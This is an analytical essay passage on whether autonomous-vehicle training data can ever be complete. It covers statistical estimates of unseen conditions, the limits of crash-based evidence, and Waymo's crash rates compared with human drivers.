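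Developers of recent driving models claim that their models generalise more dependably. These models draw on the broad knowledge of vision-language models and generate a chain of reasoning about the scene before choosing a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced a model of this kind from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes earlier models that learned by imitating drivers as brittle in rare, dangerous situations. It reports that further training improved the quality of the model's reasoning by 45%, as judged by another AI model, and the consistency between its reasoning and actions by 37%. *SteerVLA* (2026) reports a driving score 4.77 points above the best earlier methods on the Bench2Drive benchmark, and 8.04 points above them on 11 scenarios that SteerVLA's developers had identified as rare. The larger gain on rare scenarios is consistent with reasoning helping most where examples are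 scarce.

An independent test gives the claim partial support. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, collected 1,000 uncommon scenes over two years, including road closures, accidents and bad weather. They then asked models to plan a path through scenes from this set. A path like an expert driver's earned up to 10 points, a reasonable path that ignored the driving instruction up to 4, and a crash 0. These were some of the average scores:

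| Kind of model | Model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Driving models without reasoning | UniAD | 3.29 |
| | DMAD | 3.52 |
| Driving models with reasoning | AutoVLA | 3.13 |
| | OneVL | 3.91 |
| | Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 |
| General-purpose models with reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 |
| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 |

The general-purpose models are the most relevant to premise 3. They had no driving-specific training, yet all three scored higher than UniAD and DMAD, which were built for driving. This suggests that a model can use knowledge from elsewhere to make up for gaps in driving data. Waymo hopes its own vision-language model will do this when it encounters burning cars.

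The models' written reasoning seems to contribute less. Alpamayo 2 carried out everything in its stated reasoning in only 14% of scenes. When Wagner and colleagues hid the reasoning from the part of the model that plans the path, the model's score barely changed, from 5.06 to 5.10. The written reasoning is therefore probably not what makes Alpamayo 2 better in rare scenes.

These results still don't overturn premise 3. The scenes were uncommon, but any developer knows about road closures and bad weather, so the test shows more about scarce conditions than about unimagined ones. It also didn't simulate how other road users would react. More fundamentally, premise 3 is that there is no guarantee, and a higher average doesn't provide one. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* warns that two networks can perform equally well by the measure used in training and have completely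 different weaknesses.

Better generalisation can make the premise less important. People also meet things that nobody taught them about. Koopman recalls seeing a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowing down because something looked odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that was invisible from the car. Koopman didn't need to identify the leash to respond safely. A car that reliably noticed when a scene was strange, and slowed down, could drive safely despite many gaps in its training data. Koopman doubts that current systems can do this, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in such cases.

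### Proof without a list

Premise 4 is false as a general statement about proof. Mathematicians can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without listing the even numbers, because the definition of an even number covers all of them. Engineers might similarly try to prove that a car never drives too fast to stop within the stretch of road its sensors show to be clear, and such a proof would cover obstacles that nobody had imagined.

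A formal proof about the car's behaviour would still assume that the sensors detect whatever is on the road and that the tyres grip as expected. A thin chain or a patch of oil could make these assumptions false. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, accept that formal proofs could help but ask whether their assumptions would be vulnerable to edge cases. Because such a proof would be about the car's behaviour, it could also succeed even if the training data was incomplete.

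Premise 4 is therefore easier to defend if it requires a complete description of the relevant conditions, which could be a definition instead of a list. The conclusion still follows, because nobody has a definition of "driving condition that matters" comparable to the definition of an even number.

Statistics offers a different way round the missing list. One method, which *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* describes, treats collecting scenarios as drawing balls from an urn. If a kind of scenario makes up a share p of all scenarios, the chance that n independent recordings contain none of that kind is

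(1 − p)ⁿ

If one scenario in 1,000 is of a particular kind, the chance of having recorded no example of it falls to 5% after about 3,000 recordings. To calculate this, the developer needs to know only how common the kind is, not what it is.

A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, now known as Good–Turing estimation, doesn't require even that. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind:

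P(new kind) ≈ N₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. A large N₁ suggests that there are more kinds still to be seen. Suppose a company sorts 10,000 unusual events from its logs into kinds, and 40 kinds have a single example. The estimate is 40 / 10,000, so about 0.4% of future unusual events will be of a kind the company has never seen.

Two recent papers adapt this idea to machine learning. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how much of a system's use falls in conditions with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. This measure fits the definition of a coverage gap better than a count of entirely absent conditions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper bound on the total probability of failures that testers have not yet seen. The bound stays valid even if testers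 look at the results as they come in and decide when to stop.

This is the best objection to the open-world argument because it replaces an impossible proof with a number that can be calculated. But the number is reliable only if each observation is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution, and ordinary changes on the road violate that assumption. A fleet that collects data from January to September records no Halloween costumes, then encounters thousands in one evening. Koopman and colleagues use Halloween as an example, along with tornadoes and the change to daylight saving time. Poddey and colleagues add that developers cannot establish that a sample is representative without knowing which features of the world are relevant to the car, so the problem in premise 1 remains.

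A developer who offers a bound on unseen conditions also concedes the argument's conclusion. A bound of 0.4% on the share of unusual events that will be of a new kind measures how incomplete the data may be, without showing that it is complete.

### Complete for which purpose?

Standards and laws define completeness relative to a purpose or an ODD, so a critic can fairly object that the open-world argument is aimed at a requirement nobody has set. Poddey and colleagues themselves say that a model of the world can never be complete in every respect, only sufficiently complete for a certain purpose in a given context. Restricting the ODD rules out some conditions, but it does not identify everything that can still happen inside it.

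They reply that developers cannot state the purpose completely either. They distinguish the written purpose from the one people have in mind. A written purpose might be "carry passengers across the city without hitting anyone". A car that waits behind a parked lorry for an hour on the way can still fulfil that purpose, but people also expected it to arrive within a reasonable time. People can usually say what a car should do once someone describes a particular situation, but they cannot go through every situation in advance.

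Completeness relative to a written purpose may be provable. If a developer's document requires 1,000 labelled examples in each of 108 combinations of conditions, anyone with access to the data can count them. The open-world argument is an objection to inferring from "the data meets our requirements" that "the data contains what the car needs", not to the first claim itself. Defining completeness by purpose does not justify that inference.

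Completeness relative to written requirements is useful evidence that a developer worked carefully, but as a reason to believe that the car will meet no surprises, it is only as good as the requirements. ISO 21448 avoids this problem by requiring only that the remaining risk be acceptable.

### What one crash can refute

Crashes enter the debate as counterexamples. Let D be the training set of a particular car:

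- If D were complete, the car would never fail because a condition was missing from D.
- The car did fail for that reason.
- Therefore, D was not complete.

This reasoning is valid, and a single failure is enough to prove that D is incomplete. But the conclusion applies only to D. If the developer adds the missing condition to create a new training set, D₂, the same crash does not prove that D₂ is incomplete. The claim that D₂ and every later set must also be incomplete needs another reason, which premise 1 would have to supply.

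Most real cases don't satisfy the second premise, which requires a failure caused by a condition missing from the training data. Crashes with other causes don't show that the data is incomplete. A slide by Koopman (2024) uses Cruise's collision with an articulated bus and Waymo's collision with a utility pole to illustrate "changing, incompletely defined environments". But Cruise's software had recognised the bus and its joint, and Waymo's had detected the pole. The collisions may show that the developers' tests were incomplete, but they are weak evidence that the training data was.

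In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman avoids this difficulty by arguing that unless equipment is defective, an automated vehicle that makes a mistake has "by definition" encountered something on which it had too little training. Under this definition, every mistake would be evidence of incomplete data, including Uber's decision to hold back braking for a second. But then the evidence is worthless, because no crash could have counted against the claim that training data is incomplete. The definition is also hard to reconcile with Koopman's observation that retraining sometimes fails, which cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. If more examples of a familiar condition do not correct the behaviour, a shortage of examples is at least not the whole explanation.

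Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) used a broader definition, in which an edge case is a rare situation that unexpectedly triggers a defect in the requirements, design or implementation. A gap in the training data is one of several possible defects under this definition, and an investigation can then determine which one was involved.

### What a run of surprises can support

One crash can't establish premise 1, but a long series of them might make it more likely. If developers keep revising their lists and vehicles keep encountering conditions that are not on them, it is reasonable to expect the next list to be incomplete too. This is induction, so it can make the premise probable but not certain.

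Only conditions that engineers had not foreseen count towards the series of surprises. Crossing trucks, jaywalkers, school buses, floods and cones were all known conditions before the famous failures involving them. The towed pickup and the pedestrian whom another car threw into the path of a Cruise robotaxi are better examples. The series of surprises is therefore much shorter than the series of crashes. Journalists and regulators selected the cases in both series because something had gone wrong, and conditions that surprised the engineers but that the car handled well rarely make the news.

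A surprise must also be more likely if premise 1 is true than if it is false. Suppose the alternative is that the list can be finished, but that developers are still working on it. In the early years of robotaxis, both views predict plenty of surprises. With invented numbers, say that a year with at least one surprise is certain if the list can never be finished and 90% likely if it can. Someone who starts at 50% for each view should then move to

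0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.53

for the view that the list can never be finished. One surprising year hardly matters. Later, if the list were nearly finished, surprises should have become rare. If the chance of a surprising year on that view had fallen to 20%, the same calculation would give 0.83. Surprises that persist after decades of driving would thus be much better evidence for premise 1 than anything from 2016 to 2026.

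The claim that conditions change relies less on induction. Electric scooters were absent from many data sets and then appeared on the streets, which shows that a list of conditions can go out of date, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The argument would hold even if no automated vehicle had ever crashed; the crashes only illustrate it. A fleet with a perfect record might have models that generalise well, staff who help when a car meets something strange, or good luck. None of these would give the developer a complete list of edge cases. Koopman regards the industry's reliance on remote workers as an admission that there are too many edge cases to catch them all.

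### From training data to requirements

Designers also work from lists, of requirements that the car must meet and of hazards that it must avoid. The same reasoning applies to them:

1. Nobody can list every requirement and hazard that matters, and new ones arise.
2. A specification is a finite document that people wrote at a particular time.
3. A car that meets every written requirement may still behave badly where the requirements are silent.
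4. To prove that a specification is complete, its designers would need a complete account of what the car must do.

No one can prove that a specification is complete. Poddey and colleagues make essentially this argument when they write that neither a system's purpose, nor its surroundings, nor its own behaviour can be expressed in a formally complete way. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, add that the terminology of industry safety standards emphasises reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards, and that operating in an open world without a human driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns.

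Tests may fail to expose an incomplete specification because the same people often write both. If engineers assume that pedestrians cross at crosswalks, they will probably place the pedestrians in their tests at crosswalks, and the car will pass. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it worse than no evidence, because the tests seem to support a wrong assumption.

The wider reading, which counts gaps in the design as well as in the data, makes more of the crashes relevant. Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and Cruise's planner did not account for the possibility that two other road users might collide. These are design omissions, so they fall outside the narrow argument about data. The towed pickup is also easier to use as evidence, because it would count whether the gap was in the data or the design.

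In return, supporters of the wider reading give up the claim that training data is a special problem, since handwritten programs and manuals for human drivers also have open-ended specifications. If being unable to prove completeness were a reason to keep machine-learned systems off the road, it would be a reason to keep everything else off it too. Critics of machine learning would need a further argument, for instance that its gaps are harder to find. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* gives one reason they might be: engineers mostly cannot interpret what a network has learned, so they rely largely on statistical tests.

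The parallel is also weaker for requirements than for data, because a requirement can be general. "After hitting anything that might be a person, stay still until someone has checked" covers countless collisions, and no set of examples can state such a rule. General rules can also cause failures, as when a Waymo feature meant to make way for buses led its cars past school buses. But designers can often limit the damage from what they have overlooked. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) proposed separating the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions that monitor them. The requirements for these safety functions would also be open-ended, but there would be fewer of them to get wrong.

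Finally, even if possible hazards are endless, designers are still responsible for failing to handle the ones they already knew about, such as jaywalkers and traffic cones.

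## What a few published failures can show about frequency and safety

The failures behind well-known crashes and recalls became public because they caused damage, attracted attention or met a legal reporting requirement. These cases show that a kind of failure can happen, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because outsiders rarely learn how many times a car handled the same condition without failing.

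### How a failure becomes known

Suppose a fleet encounters 1,000 mattresses lying in the road. Its cars steer around 990 of them, brake very late and stop just short of eight, and hit two. A bystander films one of the collisions, and that video is all the public sees. The public would have seen the same video if the fleet had encountered only two mattresses and hit both.

Crash reports also leave out the eight near misses and dangerous behaviour that involves no collision. The illegal passing of school buses in Austin became widely known largely because a school district counted the incidents.

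Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) note that the Uber and Cruise crashes may not represent the overall crash record of automated vehicles (*Rise of the machines*, 2026). The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety officials, similarly warned against overreacting to "a single viral video" in comments to Smart Cities Dive.

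### Studies that start from all reported crashes

Researchers can avoid hand-picking cases by starting from every crash that companies had to report. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with an ADS or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They matched crashes that happened in similar circumstances and found that vehicles with an ADS were less likely to crash than human-driven vehicles in most scenarios. The two exceptions, which Jang (2026) summarises in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, were dawn or dusk, when ADS crashes were 5.25 times as frequent, and turning, when they were 1.98 times as frequent.

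Dawn and dusk come every day, so if the first figure reflects a coverage gap, the gap is in a condition that every developer knows about. The figure may instead reflect a sensing limit in low sun, or the automated vehicles may have driven more at those hours, which a comparison based on crashes alone can't rule out.

Jang's own study examines how the mix of crash types differs between automated and human-driven vehicles. This doesn't require mileage data, so the study can include every operator. It assembles 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 and compares the driverless ones up to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle hit the one in front about 12 times for every 100 times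 another vehicle hit it from behind.

The recalls over collisions with poles and other fixed objects involved single-vehicle crashes, which are an unusual type of crash for robotaxis. But the share of crashes that are of one type doesn't show whether robotaxis crash more or less often than human drivers.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, studied the causes of more than 200 California crashes involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox vehicles. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) describes the results without naming the study, which is probably Cummings and Bauchwitz's *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*. Only 10% of the crashes resulted from a car failing to detect an object. About half involved a car detecting an object that wasn't there, and nearly a third resulted from unexpected actions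 by other vehicles.

Undetected objects account for one crash in ten here, but gaps in training data could cause other kinds of failure too. Too few examples of steam or shadows could make a network detect obstacles that don't exist, and too few examples of drivers reversing out of driveways could make it misjudge those drivers. The one-in-ten figure is therefore not an estimate of how many crashes came from coverage gaps, and none of these studies had access to the training data.

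Published accounts of failures also depend on what the companies report. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' descriptions of their crashes and checked the results against separate data on where the vehicles made contact. In 26 crashes, the contact data indicated that the automated vehicle had done the hitting, but the model agreed on only seven. Jang attributes this to the companies' wording. The same descriptions could easily mislead a human reader too.

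### What a record without fatal crashes proves

Fatal crashes matter most, but they are so rare that even a large fleet has few or none. If they happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

If a fleet's fatal crash rate is r per mile, the probability of no fatal crash in n miles falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A fleet with no fatal crash in n miles therefore has a rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

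Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles that Waymo drove from 2021 to 2024, so the upper bound on its fatal crash rate is 3 / 50 million, or 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's record was thus compatible with a rate nearly three times the human rate. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

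In their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. Waymo's fleet reached the lower end of that range within a decade, with a reported 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. At the human rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about 136 million miles without one would have been enough to show that Waymo's rate was lower.

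But *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. With two crashes instead of none, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate rises from 3/n to about 6.3/n, where n is the number of miles driven. That gives 5.0 per 100 million miles. Even if there had been no more fatal crashes by June 2026, the bound would be 2.3 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate.

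Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, pointed out to Zipper that two deaths in 127 million miles is worse than the American average of about one per 80 million. But that average counts deaths, while Waymo's figure counts its vehicles' involvement in fatal crashes. A collision between two cars that kills one person counts as one death but two involvements. Measured by involvement, Waymo looks better than the human drivers in the IIHS study, who had one per 45 million miles. Two crashes are too few to support either conclusion.

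Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so the company added roughly 100 million in six months. At that pace it would reach 2 billion in about 2035, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

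### Ten common hazards or 10,000 rare ones

The 3/n bound also applies to road conditions. If Waymo's cars haven't encountered a particular condition in 271.3 million miles, it probably arises less than once per 90 million miles on the roads they drive. But if there are many such conditions, the cars could encounter one of them much more often than that.

In two hypothetical worlds, every encounter with a hazard is equally dangerous. One world has ten kinds of hazard, and the other has 10,000, each a thousand times rarer than those in the first. Statisticians would say the second world has a heavy tail, because much of its total risk comes from kinds of hazard that are individually very rare.

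| | Ten common kinds | 10,000 rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind arises | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
| All kinds together arise | 10 times per million miles | 10 times per million miles |
| Expected encounters in 271.3 million miles | 2,713 | 2,713 |
| Kinds met at least once | 10 | About 2,380 |
| Risk removed by fixing ten kinds | 100% | 0.1% |
| Risk removed by fixing every kind met | 100% | About 24% |

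A crash rate alone can't distinguish ten common kinds of condition from 10,000 rare ones when both produce the same number of encounters. If there are ten common kinds, collecting examples of each is enough. But with 10,000 rare kinds, collecting examples after each failure leaves about three-quarters of the risk in place after 271 million miles, so the developer has to rely on cars that respond safely to things they don't recognise.

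Most of the recalls seem to reflect a small number of recurring problems, because familiar things such as school buses and construction zones caused trouble repeatedly. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, told Zipper that about 95% of the accidents and disengagements of automated vehicles happen in situations that are routine for humans.

Yet the record would probably look much like this in either case, because companies and regulators look for patterns, and an odd event leads to a recall when it repeats. In 271.3 million miles, a hazard that arises once per billion miles will usually produce one strange event or none, and if nobody is hurt, it may never reach a regulator. About 27 of the 10,000 rare kinds would still turn up three or more times by chance, enough to fill a long list of recalls with hazards that look common.

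The grouping also matters, since the 16 collisions with gates and chains could count as one recurring hazard or as several rarer ones.

A company could make progress on the question by applying Good–Turing estimation to its internal logs. The method uses the number of kinds of event seen exactly once. In the world with ten kinds, almost none would appear only once, while in the other, about 2,070 of the 2,713 events would be the only one of their kind. Real roads presumably lie somewhere between the two, and should move toward the second as developers fix the common hazards and leave the rare ones.

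### Waymo's crash rates and human drivers'

Someone who infers from all this that robotaxis must be dangerous has to explain Waymo's crash record. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its main results, among them 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo has since applied the same methods to its 271.3 million miles:

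| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo's figures come from the crash reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of fault. The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the benchmark for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

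The top row of the table is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. That difference is far too large to be chance, but with so few crashes the exact percentage is uncertain. The data also stop in June. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) describes a November crash involving two Waymo cars that left one person with life-threatening injuries. Police were still investigating, and the report does not establish who caused it.

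Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. The study found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance.

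### How far the comparison holds up

In January 2026, Liu told Zipper that he had not yet seen an unbiased, transparent analysis of automated vehicle safety. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly fills that gap, although its mileage data still came from Waymo. Its three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

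The judgement about reporting is subjective, and it greatly affects the comparison. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes of any size over those miles, or about 7.4 per million, which would look worse than the human figure. But Waymo had to report scrapes that most human drivers would never report. This probably explains much of the difference from Cummings's results, in which Waymo had about 10 crashes per million miles and average human drivers had 2.24.

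Cummings also argued that automated vehicles provoke rear-end crashes by braking for no reason. If Waymo's cars did this often, other drivers should have run into them unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found instead that Waymo's cars were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than human drivers were, although with only 13 such crashes the result is barely compatible with no difference.

The choice of human benchmark also has a large effect on Waymo's measured safety advantage. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27, probably in large part because they average over the whole urban area and don't correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS one.

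Other criticisms concern what Waymo's cars were doing during those miles:

- Empty cars. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody on board to be hurt. Jang found injuries in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes overall and in 44% of those with people on board. Raising Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion gives about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below Waymo's benchmark. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.
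- Slow roads. Liu objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark only partly answers this, since 48% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.
- Remote workers. Cummings argues that safety claims should disclose how much human help the cars receive. The crash rates describe the cars and their remote support together.
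- A low bar. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a fleet can beat it without driving as well as a careful person.

Police reports, insurance claims and an independent coding of the crashes together give strong evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the surface streets where they operated. The size of the difference is less certain. There is too little public mileage data to make the same comparison for other companies, and there have been too few fatal crashes to compare fatal crash rates.

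### Safer on average with gaps in the data

A crash rate adds up the risk from every condition a car meets:

R = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Each f is how often a condition arises per mile, and each p is the chance of a crash when it does. A coverage gap can make p very high for one condition but barely affect R if that condition's f is small.

Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions and a robotaxi has one. Strange conditions arise once per million miles. Humans crash in 1% of them, and the robotaxi crashes in 20% because it has no training examples of them. In total, humans have 4.01 crashes per million miles and the robotaxi has 1.2. The robotaxi has 70% fewer crashes overall, even though it is 20 times as likely to crash in strange conditions.

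Waymo's low crash rate is not evidence that its training data is complete, nor is the towed pickup evidence that its cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Because the crash rate is an average, it can also hide a problem for particular groups, for instance if the rare failures mostly affect wheelchair users or road workers.

### New software, new cities and faster roads

Past crash rates measure only the software that was running at the time. Waymo combines all its releases in one figure, on the grounds that smaller samples would have less statistical power. In early 2026, its fleet drove about 8 million miles every two weeks. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks, there would be about 11 instead of five, but the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. The release that made cars drive past stopped school buses in 2025 caused no known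 collisions, so it would not have affected these figures.

Koopman suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. This is cautious, but it makes rare harms almost impossible to measure. A release that stays in service for two months at that pace covers about 34 million miles, and even without a fatal crash the 3/n bound would be about 9 per 100 million, four times the human rate. Discarding all earlier evidence is also too strict when most of the software carries over. How much of that evidence still counts depends on what changed, which outsiders seldom know.

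Results also differ between cities. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and the IIHS study found no advantage in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's published comparison covers five areas, but its service had reached 14 cities by September 2026. Waymo says the places in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so the figures provide no direct evidence about driving in snow.

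The comparison excludes freeways because, according to Waymo, its cars have driven too few miles on them. These crash rates therefore don't apply to the type of road where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes in 2026.
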